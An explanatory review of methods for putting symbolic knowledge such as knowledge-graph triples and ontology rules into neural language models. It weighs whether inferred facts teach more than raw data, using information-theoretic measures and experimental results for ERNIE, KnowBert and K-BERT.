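# Training and prompting neural networks with symbolic knowledge, and whether it teaches more than raw data

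## Symbolic knowledge and three ways to put it into a neural network

Symbolic knowledge is knowledge written as explicit facts and rules that a computer program can use to work out further facts. Examples include Wikidata, a volunteer-maintained public database of facts, and the Gene Ontology, a structured vocabulary that biologists use to describe what genes do.

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the examples. Nobody can find a particular fact by looking at those numbers. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Saker, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference from symbolic systems with the rule that every square is a rectangle. A symbolic system stores that rule as a single line that a person can read, correct or delete, whereas a network would store it as a pattern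 of numbers spread over many units. Researchers call such a pattern a representation, or an embedding when it is a vector that stands for one word or entity.

Work on combining the two approaches has grown quickly. Saker and colleagues found 43 papers on it at five leading AI conferences between 2011 and 2020, 40 of them from 2017 or later. One hope is that a network will learn more from stated facts, and from facts that a program derives from them, than from raw data. Raw data here means text, images or records as people collected them, with no facts or rules made explicit.

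### Triples, graphs and rules

The smallest unit of symbolic knowledge is the triple, a fact written as subject, relation, object. Four triples are enough for a working example:

- (Rex, is a, beagle)
- (beagle, subclass of, dog)
- (dog, subclass of, mammal)
- (mammal, subclass of, warm-blooded animal)

"Is a" links an individual to a class, and "subclass of" links one class to another. In everyday English, "is a" can express both, but a program must distinguish them to avoid wrong inferences. In an example from W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026), an introduction to the triple format from the body that sets web standards, Jumbo is an elephant and elephant is a species, but it does not follow that Jumbo is a species.

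A set of triples can be drawn as a network, with each entity as a point and each triple as a labelled arrow. A large network of this kind is called a knowledge graph. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) define it as a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world, though they acknowledge that the definition remains contentious. The term became widely used after Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012.

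An ontology is a formal statement of the classes and relations in a domain and the rules they obey. The three "subclass of" triples above form a tiny ontology, and the triple about Rex is data it applies to. Besides class hierarchies, real ontologies can include rules, such as that "beside" works in both directions, that "over" is the reverse of "under", or that nothing is both a dog and a surfboard.

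A rule is an if-then pattern with blanks in it. Rex needs only two, both of which appear in W3C's *RDF 1.2 Semantics* (2026):

- If x is a C, and C is a subclass of D, then x is a D.
- If C is a subclass of D, and D is a subclass of E, then C is a subclass of E.

A reasoner is a program that applies such rules. It looks for triples that fit the "if" part, fills in the blanks and writes down the "then" part. With the first rule it proceeds like this:

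1. Rex is a beagle, and beagle is a subclass of dog, so Rex is a dog.
2. Rex is a dog, and dog is a subclass of mammal, so Rex is a mammal.
3. Rex is a mammal, and mammal is a subclass of warm-blooded animal, so Rex is a warm-blooded animal.

The second rule yields three more triples: beagles are mammals, beagles are warm-blooded, and dogs are warm-blooded. From the four statements someone wrote down (the asserted knowledge), the reasoner has derived six more (the inferred knowledge). The procedure doesn't depend on what a dog is, and the steps would be the same if every name were replaced with a nonsense syllable. The conclusions are also only as reliable as the premises. If someone had entered beagles as a subclass of reptiles, the reasoner would have derived that Rex is a reptile in the same way.

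Hogan and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in every case whether one graph follows from another if the graphs can use all the features of OWL, the standard language for ontologies. Practical reasoners therefore either accept a restricted language or miss some conclusions. *A Scoping Review of Neurosymbolic Reasoning over Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*, by Loesch, Dumontier and Celebi, names two established reasoners. ELK is built for a lightweight part of OWL that suits very large class hierarchies, and HermiT handles a richer language.

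### Deductive closure and materialization

The deductive closure of a knowledge base is the set of all statements that follow from it, including the asserted ones. Mashkova, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2024) write it as $T^{\vdash} = \{\phi \mid T \vdash \phi\}$ in *Enhancing Geometric Ontology Embeddings for EL++ with Negative Sampling*, where $T \vdash \phi$ means that the statement φ can be derived from the theory T. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) writes the closure of a graph G under an ontology O as $\mathrm{Cl}_O(G)$.

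Materialization means computing inferred facts and storing them beside the asserted ones. The reasoner applies its rules, adds the conclusions to the graph, and repeats until a pass produces nothing new. The Rex graph stops growing at ten triples. A system can instead leave the graph unchanged and expand each query when it arrives. To find all warm-blooded animals, it would also search for beagles, dogs and mammals.

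Inferred links soon outnumber asserted ones. In a chain of ten classes, each a subclass of the next, nine links are asserted. Eight more can be inferred between classes two steps apart, seven between classes three steps apart, and so on down to one between the bottom class and the top, for a total of 36 inferred links. A chain of n classes has n − 1 asserted links and (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 inferred ones, so a chain of 100 classes has 99 asserted and 4,851 inferred. Hogan and colleagues warn that, depending on the rules and the data, a materialized graph can become too large to manage.

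The 36 links all depend on the original nine. Deleting the middle link of the chain removes the support for 24 of the 36, and a false link in its place may lead to up to 24 false conclusions.

The count of 36 leaves out trivial links, such as each class being a subclass of itself, and the endless list of built-in statements that the W3C standard includes about its own vocabulary. Mashkova and colleagues observe that the full closure is usually infinite. For example, in a slightly richer language than the one used for Rex, if beagles are dogs, then every friend of a beagle is a friend of a dog, every friend of a friend of a beagle is a friend of a friend of a dog, and so on without end. People therefore always materialize some finite part of the closure that they expect to be useful.

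On real data, reasoning can add a sizeable number of statements without causing an explosion. In *On the Potential of Logic and Reasoning in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Herron, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde ran a reasoner over a collection of photographs in which people had marked some of the relations between objects, such as one thing being under another. This raised the average number of marked relations per training image by a factor of 2.5. The added relations may not give a network anything to learn, however, because by the logician's definition an inferred statement contains no new information.

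### Pre-training, fine-tuning and prompting

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. In pre-training, engineers run it over a very large amount of text, compare its predictions with the actual next word, and adjust its weights to make that word slightly more probable. Some models, such as Google's BERT, learn to fill in hidden words instead. Nobody labels any sentence as a fact, but the model still learns grammar, idiom and a good deal of knowledge, about dogs for example, because these help it predict words.

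Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model, usually on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions or summarizing medical notes. It changes the weights again, from a better starting point than in pre-training. A prompt is the text that a model receives when somebody uses it. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so a prompt affects the model's calculations only while it is part of the input.

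Infusion, the giving of symbolic knowledge to a network, can use any of these three.

**As training sentences.** A program turns the triples into ordinary text (verbalization) and mixes it into the pre-training text: "Rex is a beagle. Beagles are dogs. Dogs are mammals. Mammals are warm-blooded." If the reasoner has run first, "Rex is warm-blooded" can be included too. The sentences need not be elegant. *Neuro-symbolic Architectures for Context Understanding* (2020) turned the triple (book, AtLocation, library) into "book at location library" and trained BERT on such strings, with little gain in performance. For a second set of triples, it hid words only in the object position, so the model had to supply the end of each fact. In the Rex example, the model would have to complete "Rex is a …".

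The same facts can be written as **question-and-answer pairs** for fine-tuning. One pair might be "What breed is Rex?" and "Beagle". Another might be "Is Rex warm-blooded?" and either "Yes" or a longer answer that gives the steps through beagles, dogs and mammals. The designer must choose whether to include such derived answers in the training data, and the choice affects what a later test can show. A model trained on the answer "Rex is warm-blooded" may just remember it, while a model trained only on the four asserted facts has to combine them.

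The four sentences can be added as **lines in the prompt**, above the question "Is Rex warm-blooded?", so that the model can use them in its answer. A user can type them in, but more often a program searches the knowledge graph for triples that mention Rex and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If someone corrects the graph, later prompts will include the correction, whereas a fact in the weights stays until further training changes it.

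Not all methods fit neatly under these three headings. The method in *Infusing Knowledge into Large Language Models with Contextual Prompts* (2024) looks up passages about the entities in a triple and adds them to the prompts used for fine-tuning, but leaves them out when the trained model is used. The prompts are therefore a way of training the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort methods into five groups by when they are applied. The first two, rewriting the training text and altering the network or its training task, both belong to pre-training. The third is fine-tuning, the fourth is retrieval, and the fifth is checking or correcting an answer after the model has produced it.

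### Systems that call a reasoner

A system can use symbolic knowledge without its network learning any of it. If an assistant answers the question about Rex by querying a reasoner and passing on its "yes", the answer is right, but the network's own knowledge of Rex is unchanged. Loesch and colleagues, following a classification by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, distinguish systems in which symbolic knowledge constrains or supervises training from networks that call a reasoning module while running. The second approach is now common practice. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that the most advanced language models already use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers, both as tools at run time and as sources of supervision in training.

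The same reasoner can serve in either role, as an example from Herron and colleagues shows. A network labels a photograph as showing a dog wearing a surfboard. The reasoner finds that this would make the surfboard both wearable and non-wearable, which the ontology forbids. If the system only discards the label, the network is just as likely to produce it again. But counting the contradiction as an error during training, which amounts to a logical penalty, changes the weights, and the knowledge begins to enter the network.

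Prompting is harder to classify because, like delegating a question to a reasoner, it leaves the network's weights unchanged. When the prompt contains four lines about Rex, the network itself has to connect them. When the network delegates the question, the reasoner connects them, so a correct answer is evidence about the combined system. In a borderline arrangement, the reasoner derives "Rex is warm-blooded" and a program pastes that line into the prompt. This still counts as infusion, of inferred knowledge, but the network has little left to do except copy.

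### The claim, taken apart

The claim that stated and inferred knowledge teaches a network more than raw data does rests on four premises:

1. The knowledge base holds something that the raw data lacks, or contains only in a form that is hard to learn from.
2. Inference adds to it, so that a network gains from the inferred statements something it would not gain from the asserted ones.
3. The network takes the knowledge in and uses it.
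4. The result beats raw data on equal terms.

If the second premise fails, a weaker claim about asserted facts can survive. The other three are all necessary.

The first premise has plenty of support in the literature as a general statement. According to *A short Survey* (2024), knowledge graphs supply context and precise facts that are difficult to get from traditional pre-training. How far that holds must depend on which facts are needed. The fact that beagles are dogs appears many times in any large collection of web text, but a particular pet named Rex may not be mentioned at all.

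For the second premise, Herron and colleagues offer the intuition that a graph should give a network more to learn once all its implicit facts are made explicit. They add that more triples do not always improve results, and that performance fell in some studies. On the third premise, they report that when researchers repeated several published experiments that gave language models embeddings from knowledge graphs, the effect was indistinguishable from that of random noise. This suggests that a network does not necessarily use the knowledge it is given.

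Marra and colleagues come closest to the fourth premise. They suggest that explicit logical knowledge could reduce what a network has to learn, and so allow smaller models, less training data and better accuracy. They call this a research hypothesis and caution that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints can make a model worse. A fair test has to hold constant the starting model, the amount of training, the computing budget and the test questions. It also has to control for the extra training material, which is the easiest thing to overlook. A model trained on a million additional sentences from a knowledge graph should be compared with one trained on a million additional sentences of ordinary text about the same subjects, because a model with no additional training would probably do worse than both.

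## What it means to be more informative than raw data

The logician's objection to inferred knowledge has three premises:

1. A reasoner computes the inferred statements from the asserted ones and from nothing else.
2. Computing on data cannot add information to it.
3. A network can learn from a statement only if the statement adds information.

If all three premises hold, a network that already has the asserted facts gains nothing from the inferred ones. It is a theorem that computation adds no information, but the rest of the argument is easier to challenge. A reasoner also needs rules to infer new facts, and those rules may be new to the network. A network with limited computing power may also learn from statements that add no information in the theorem's sense.

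### The data processing inequality

The theorem concerns mutual information, a measure from Claude Shannon's information theory. The mutual information of X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the data processing inequality in this form, where t is any function:

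$$I(t(X); Y) \le I(X; Y)$$

So nothing that anyone computes from X can reduce uncertainty about Y by more than X itself does.

A reader who knows the names in the ten-class chain but not their order faces 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and so lacks log₂(10!), or about 21.8 bits. The nine asserted links settle the order and supply all 21.8 bits. The 36 inferred links bring the number of statements to 45 but add no information, because the order is already known. In a chain of 100 classes, the 99 asserted links supply about 525 bits and the 4,851 inferred ones supply none.

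Philosophers reached the same result from a definition of information. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) describes the standard view, on which the information in a statement P is the set of possibilities that P excludes, and its size is −log Pr(P). A valid conclusion is true in every case where its premises are true, so it excludes nothing that they don't already exclude. Carl Hempel's example was the step from "this figure is a right triangle" to "this figure is a triangle". He allowed that a conclusion could be psychologically new to someone who had not noticed it, but held that it never goes beyond the premises.

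### When the rules are new

A reasoner needs rules as well as facts, and a second version of the theorem makes their contribution visible. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the bound for a transformation f as

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

where c is a constant. The output can contain more than the input did, by up to the length of the program that transformed it.

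Suppose a network is given nine triples in an invented vocabulary, beginning with (dax, blick, wug) and (wug, blick, fep). Nothing in them shows whether "blick" carries over from one link to the next, as "subclass of" does, or does not, as with "parent of". The 36 inferred triples show that it does carry over, so they contain a rule that the original nine lacked.

This gain is real but small when the rule is simple. Transitivity takes one line to state, whether the chain has ten classes or a hundred, and once a few examples have revealed it, thousands more add nothing new about the rule. English text also contains plenty of evidence that "subclass of" is transitive. By contrast, pharmacologists wrote the rules in an ontology of drug interactions using knowledge that is absent from, say, a hospital's patient records. Conclusions drawn from the records with those rules can reduce uncertainty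 about patients more than the records alone can. The data processing inequality still holds, but it applies to the records and the rules together. Whether inferred statements add information therefore depends partly on whether the "raw data" in the comparison already included the rules.

### Surface and depth information

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka thought it scandalous that logicians had no account of how deduction informs anyone. If it never does, he asked, "what point would there otherwise be to logic and mathematics?" His *Surface Information and Depth Information* (1970) proposed distinguishing two quantities. *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics* (2005), a later summary by Hintikka, explains that a set of statements often seems to leave open some possibilities that it in fact excludes, and that only inference can reveal this. Depth information is measured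 without these merely apparent possibilities, so deduction cannot change it. Surface information is measured with them included, so it grows as inference eliminates them.

In Hintikka's scheme, surface information grows when an argument has to introduce new individuals. Suppose that every dog has a mother, who is also a dog. To conclude that a dog named Rex has a grandmother, a reasoner must introduce Rex's mother and then her mother, neither of whom the premises name.

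Hintikka's proposal is of limited help with ontologies. D'Agostino and Floridi point out that it does not cover inferences that involve only properties of single things. Class membership is such a property, so the proposal covers none of the six inferred triples in the Rex example. It also treats propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", as uninformative, although propositional problems can be very hard. For example, the printed digits of a sudoku determine the whole grid, but most people still find the solution informative.

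D'Agostino and Floridi therefore tie information to the work of extracting it. Computer scientists generally believe that no algorithm can decide every propositional inference in a reasonable time, so it makes little sense to credit a reader with all the consequences of some premises. Their measure depends on temporary assumptions, such as those made when arguing by cases. An inference that needs none is uninformative, and deeper nesting of assumptions makes an inference more informative. The step from "Rex is a beagle" to "Rex is a dog" needs no temporary assumption, and neither do the next two steps, so the conclusion that Rex is warm-blooded is uninformative on this measure too. Anyone defending materialized class hierarchies has to argue from the limits of a particular learner.

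### V-information

Xu and colleagues built such limits into the definition of information. They start with a predictive family V, the set of models that the learner is able to use. Each model f takes an input x, or an empty input ∅, and assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the lowest average error that any model in the family can achieve:

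$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

The predictive V-information from X to Y is the improvement over having no input:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

V-information equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible model. With a smaller V, the data processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computation could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and decrypted versions have the same mutual information with any fact that the message reveals. But for a realistic language-processing model, decrypting the message raises its V-information from almost none to a good deal, even though decryption is a deterministic calculation.

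Suppose we pick two classes at random from the ten-class chain and ask whether the first is a subclass of the second. The answer is yes for 45 of the 90 ordered pairs, so the uncertainty is one bit. Let V contain only models that can look up an exact link in a list but cannot join links together. With the nine asserted links, such a model finds the link in 9 of the 90 cases. In the other 81, its best estimate of the probability of "yes" is 36/81, which leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty. The average over all 90 pairs is 0.89 bits, so the nine links contain only about 0.11 bits of usable information about the answer. If the list has all 45 links, the model finds the link exactly when the answer is yes, and the usable information rises to one bit. For a model that can follow links from class to class, both lists contain one bit of usable information, so materialization adds none.

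Whether to call this new information is partly a matter of taste, and the numbers are the same either way. Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies V-information to testing datasets, instead describes a transformation as creating no information and only making existing information more usable.

V-information measures what a model can get from an input when it makes a prediction. It is therefore a better measure for facts in a prompt than for facts in training text, where we want to know what the network retains after seeing a large body of data.

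### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure for training data in January 2026. They call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Let X be a whole dataset and T a limit on computing time. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to datasets within that limit, P* is the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the program and the data encoded with its help:

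$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The epiplexity, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, is the length of that program in bits. The remainder, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to a learner with that much time. A million coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program helps to predict them. The sequence 010101… has little of either. Epiplexity is high when a long program makes the data so much more predictable that it saves more bits than it takes up.

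Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate the quantity by training neural networks. A rough estimate is the area between a network's loss curve (its prediction error during training) and the curve's final level. If the error keeps falling for a long time, the network is learning a lot of structure.

The measure is a response to three statements that are provable in classical information theory and hard to square with practice:

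- **Deterministic transformations cannot increase information.** Yet AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, began with little more than the rules of chess and ended with megabytes of learned strategy in its weights.
- **The order of the data makes no difference to its total information.** Yet language models predict English text better from left to right than in reverse.
- **A model trained to predict data can at best match the process that produced it.** Yet the author of a murder mystery can simply choose the culprit and write the clues around that choice, whereas a model that predicts the name just before it appears has to work backwards from the clues.

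Finzi and colleagues trace all three conflicts to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Their experiment on deterministic transformations used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The team started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first, using 100 million tokens (the symbols that encode the rows) for each rule.

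The rules are equally short, since each is a table with eight entries, but their epiplexity differed. It was low under rule 15, where the models quickly learned to predict the last row, and under rule 30, where they made no progress because the output was effectively random to them. It was high under rule 54, where the error fell slowly throughout training.

In all three cases the last row can be deduced from the first, just as an inferred triple can be deduced from asserted ones. A computer that can apply rule 54 forty-eight times needs only the rule. A network without enough computation for that has to find shortcuts that are not in the eight-entry table, such as recognizing patterns that travel along the row and learning what happens when they collide. In a related experiment, some models worked through the intermediate rows. Above a certain amount of computation, they suddenly did better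 than models that predicted the last row directly, probably because they had found the short step-by-step solution. Epiplexity also dropped sharply. The extra structure was worth learning only for models without enough computation to run the rule.

### Which inferences have something to teach

Finzi and colleagues conclude that anyone who generates training data should avoid transformations that a short, fast program can undo. This follows from one of their bounds, under which transforming a dataset can increase its total information (epiplexity plus time-bounded entropy) by at most the length of a program that reverses the transformation, plus a constant, if the learner has time to run that program.

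Materializing a class hierarchy is easy to undo. A few lines of code can delete every link that has a longer route between the same two classes, which leaves the original nine links in the ten-class chain. Under the bound, the 36 inferred links can therefore add very little information, except for a learner with too little computation to perform even this deletion. Conclusions that take a long search to find, such as difficult proofs, seem more likely to add information.

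How much a learner gains from data also depends on what it already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026), a theoretical paper on what investors can learn from market data, gives the example of a program that simulates financial crises. The epiplexity of the program's output can collapse once the learner has the code. By the same reasoning, a network that has already learned a rule and can apply it should learn little from inferred triples. They could still help a network that knows the rule but cannot reliably chain it.

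None of these measures can establish that a dataset will be useful for a given task, and epiplexity doesn't depend on the task at all. Finzi and colleagues trained models on a large collection of chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final board and the other with the final board first. The board-first format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the models trained on it were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

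V-information does specify a target, but it is defined by the best model in the family, which training may not find. Neither measure depends on whether the data is true. A chain of reasoning with a false step in the middle contains as many bits as a correct one, and a network can learn its false conclusions just as well.

### The same dispute in the 1980s

AI researchers had already argued about this in connection with explanation-based learning, in which a program solves a problem, uses its existing rules to work out why the solution succeeded, and stores the result as a new rule for similar problems. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, asked whether such a program learns anything. At the "knowledge level", a term from the computer scientist Allen Newell, a system is credited with everything that follows from what it knows, so anybody who has heard the rules of chess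 already knows how to play perfectly. On that description, the program gains speed but no knowledge. Dietterich found this unsatisfying for grandmasters, who seem to know more than beginners, and suggested dividing a grandmaster into two systems. One has the rules and could in principle search through every game. The other is a growing store of familiar positions, and it does gain knowledge. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, observed that a program must keep testing whether its stored rules apply, which can take more time than the rules save. This became known as the utility problem. Minton's system, PRODIGY, compared the search each rule saved with the work of using it, and discarded rules that took more work than they saved. According to Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, it typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated,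 and solved problems two to three times faster with them. For a neural network, inferred sentences take up training time. If the training text includes every link, direct or inferred, in a chain of 100 classes, 98% of those sentences are inferred, and each takes the place of a sentence that might have taught the network more.

### Three readings of the claim

"Teaches a network more than raw data" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

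Symbolic knowledge can be called more informative than raw data if a network trained with it answers more test questions correctly than a network trained on raw data. This is the most common meaning and the easiest to test, but the result may depend on how much raw data the second network had.

Symbolic knowledge might let a network reach the same accuracy with less data. Suppose one network needs 10,000 labelled photographs to reach 80% accuracy, and another needs 2,000 photographs and an ontology. The second has learned from less data, even if both are equally accurate when photographs are plentiful. To test for this, researchers have to train both networks on several amounts of data and compare their learning curves. They also have to decide what counts as data, because the ontology is an input too. It may have taken years to build, so using fewer photographs may not reduce the total labour.

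Being more informative can also mean producing better representations, which are the patterns of numbers inside the network. The usual test is to freeze the network, train a small classifier on its internal vectors, and see whether the classifier can recover some property, such as whether an animal is a mammal. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about a property in a form that lets a downstream model use little of it. A powerful classifier might therefore recover the property equally well from two networks while a simple one succeeds with only one of them. Any such result is relative to a predictive family, just as V-information is. The test also doesn't show whether the network itself uses the property when it answers a question.

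### What to compare with

A study's baseline, the rival that the infused network has to beat, determines what a gain can show. Four are especially useful.

| Baseline | What the rival network receives | What a win over it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Nothing | That the added material had no effect |
| Same source as plain text | The articles or records behind the triples, as people wrote them | That the facts would have helped as much in their original form |
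| Equal tokens and compute | Ordinary text of the same length, with the same computing budget | That the gain came from additional training alone |
| Random knowledge | Unrelated facts in the same format | That the format helped and the content did not matter |

The plain-text baseline comes closest to testing the claim as people usually state it. If a program extracted the triples from encyclopedia articles, and a network trained on those articles does as well as one given the triples, converting the text into triples gained nothing. This comparison is harder when volunteers entered the facts directly into a database, because researchers then have to find or write text with the same content.

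Using the same number of tokens does not always mean using the same amount of compute. By the standard estimate that Finzi and colleagues use, training a network with N parameters (its weights) on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so two networks of the same size trained on the same number of tokens need roughly equal training compute. Using a trained network takes about 2N operations per token. A system that adds 50 triples to every prompt therefore uses extra compute to process them each time someone asks a question, in addition to the time a reasoner takes to run.

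A result that looks strong can fail to beat the random-knowledge baseline, as happened in the repeated experiments where knowledge-graph embeddings had no more effect than noise.

Studies of inferred knowledge also need to compare it with the asserted facts alone. For the ten-class chain, a fair comparison would train one network on all 45 links once each and another on the nine asserted links five times each, preferably in varied wording, so that both train on 45 sentences. If the network trained on all 45 links does better, repetition of the asserted facts cannot explain the difference.

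### Two confounds

Even a study with all these baselines can be misleading if a stronger model writes the training data. Researchers often ask a large language model to turn triples into fluent sentences or into questions with worked answers. Given the four Rex triples, the model might add that beagles are scent hounds or that mammals nurse their young, neither of which is in the graph. It may also add a clear way of setting out an argument. The smaller network then learns from the large model as well as from the graph. In the Kolmogorov bound, f now includes an entire language model, so K(f) is enormous. Researchers can avoid this problem by using fixed sentence templates. Alternatively, they can have the same large model write the baseline's training text from the raw articles, so that both networks benefit equally.

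The other confound arises when the test questions come from the graph that supplied the training facts. The infused network was then trained on the same entities, relations and sometimes wording as the test, while the comparison network was not, so a gain may disappear on questions from other sources. With inferred knowledge, the overlap can be total. A network trained on the materialized ten-class chain has seen all 45 pairs for which the answer to "Is A a subclass of B?" is yes, so it can pass the test by recalling them. Researchers could check whether the network learned the rule from the inferred links by training both networks on the nine asserted links of a second chain with new names, then asking only about that chain's inferred links.

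## Training on facts from knowledge graphs

Inferred facts can help a network only if it uses the facts it receives, so this section starts with asserted facts. Researchers have trained networks on these in two main ways. They either attach the facts to ordinary text, as extra vectors or words beside the relevant names, or rewrite them as sentences or questions. Attachment was popular from 2019, when BERT was new. Its published results looked good, but another team later cast doubt on them by replacing the facts with random ones.

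### Attaching facts to text

A program that attaches facts to a sentence has to work out which entities the sentence mentions, for example whether "Rex" means a dog, a dinosaur or a king. This step is called entity linking. In *ERNIE*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) used an existing tool to link names in English Wikipedia to entries in Wikidata. They represented the entries by vectors from TransE, a method that adjusts the vectors for a graph's entities and relations until the subject's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the object's. In the Rex graph, the vector for "beagle" plus the vector for "subclass of" should be close to the vector for "dog".

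Their motivating example is a sentence about Bob Dylan writing both "Blowin' in the Wind" and *Chronicles: Volume One*. A reader who doesn't know that the first is a song and the second is a book can't tell that Dylan is both a songwriter and an author.

ERNIE starts from BERT's weights. Its lower six layers process the words as BERT does. In each of the upper six, the vector w of a name's first token meets the vector e of the linked entity:

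$$h = \sigma(W_t w + W_e e + b)$$

The matrices W_t and W_e and the vector b are learned during training, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. The layer uses h to compute a new word vector and a new entity vector, so each now depends on both the word and the entity. Words without a linked entity go through the same step without the e term. To make the network use the entity vectors, Zhang and colleagues also trained it to match each name to the right entity among those in the sentence. They hid the link in 15% of cases and substituted a wrong entity in 5%.

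ERNIE beat BERT on tests about entities. On Open Entity, where a model assigns types to a name in a sentence, F1 (a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall) rose from 73.56 to 75.56. On TACRED and FewRel, a model identifies the relation a sentence expresses between two names. F1 rose from 66.00 to 67.97 on TACRED and from 84.89 to 88.32 on FewRel. Scores on general language tests showed no consistent change.

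ERNIE scored 85.79 on FewRel when fine-tuned without the entity vectors. So about 2.5 points of its 3.4-point lead over BERT depended on having the vectors during the task, and only 0.9 came from pre-training. Some of that 0.9 may come from ERNIE's additional pass over Wikipedia, which the BERT in the comparison did not have.

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations*, built the linking into the network. Their model, KnowBert, has an extra module between two of BERT's layers:

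1. A fixed lookup lists every stretch of text that might be a name, with up to 30 entities it could refer to.
2. The module compares each candidate's vector with the vector for the stretch of text, and turns the resulting scores into weights.
3. It adds the weighted average of the candidates' vectors to the vector for the text.
4. Every word in the passage can then draw on these enriched vectors through attention, the mechanism by which words in such networks influence one another.

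A name can affect words far from it, and when it is unclear which entity a name refers to, the model uses a blend of the candidates instead of a single one that may be wrong.

KnowBert adds knowledge from Wikipedia and WordNet, a database of English word senses, to BERT. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates the model has for a missing word, fell from 5.5 to 3.5. On a test of recalling Wikidata facts, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.09 to 0.31. This measure would be 1 if the right answer always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. A version with WordNet alone reached 0.22, which is surprising for a database that is mainly about word senses. Much of the added knowledge is stored outside the network, in a table of entity vectors with 406 million numbers, compared with 110 million in BERT. KnowBert also had further training on ordinary text, which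 may account for part of the gain.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *K-BERT*, put the triples into the sentence as words. Given a sentence about Tim Cook visiting Beijing, their program looks up both names, and the network receives "Tim Cook CEO Apple is visiting Beijing capital China is a City now". BERT numbers words by position, so K-BERT gives "is" the number it would have had without the insertion, right after "Cook". A table M then controls which words can influence each other:

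$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if words } i \text{ and } j \text{ are on the same branch} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The original sentence is one branch, and each inserted triple, together with the name it describes, forms another. The network adds M to its attention scores before converting them into weights, and a score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero. "Apple" can therefore influence "Cook" but not "China".

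K-BERT uses the knowledge graph only during fine-tuning and inference. Liu and colleagues kept it out of pre-training because linking two names at that stage could make their vectors almost equal. With a graph of just 13,864 medical triples, F1 for recognizing medical terms in Chinese text rose from 92.5 to 94.2. *Combining pre-trained language models and structured knowledge* (2021) points out that there is no comparison with the simpler method of adding the triples to the input as extra sentences.

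### Replacing the facts with random ones

In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the random-knowledge baseline to ERNIE, KnowBert, K-BERT, LUKE and KeBioLM. LUKE adds Wikipedia entities to RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, and KeBioLM is a biomedical model. Across 12 datasets, they fine-tuned and tested each system both with the facts that belonged to each sentence and with facts drawn at random, and repeated every experiment five times. The selected results below are F1 scores, except for KnowBert's, which are accuracy.

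| System | Test | No knowledge | Relevant facts | Random facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT | Medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 |
| K-BERT | Financial terms | 86.1 | 87.49 | 87.35 |
| ERNIE | Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 |
| ERNIE | TACRED | 66.00 | 63.79 | 63.73 |
| LUKE | Questions about a passage | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 |
| KeBioLM | Disease names | 84.7 | 87.96 | 88.57 |
| KnowBert | Word senses in context | – | 69.53 | 69.25 |

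The differences between relevant and random facts were mostly under one point and went in both directions. Random numbers did about as well as random facts, scoring 93.79 for K-BERT on medical terms and 75.07 for ERNIE on Open Entity. The no-knowledge scores come from earlier papers, and not always from the same underlying model, so comparisons with them are only approximate. Still, on most of these tests the systems beat the plain model whether their facts were relevant or random, so the content of the facts can't have produced the gain.

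Fu and colleagues suggest that the graphs are too large and complex for a network to make sense of during fine-tuning, so any facts it receives act as noise. Some noise can help training, just as slightly distorted copies of photographs help an image classifier, and this would explain why random facts also raised scores. To test the idea, they added varying numbers of triples to the end of each sentence. The gap in scores between relevant and random facts generally shrank as the number of triples grew.

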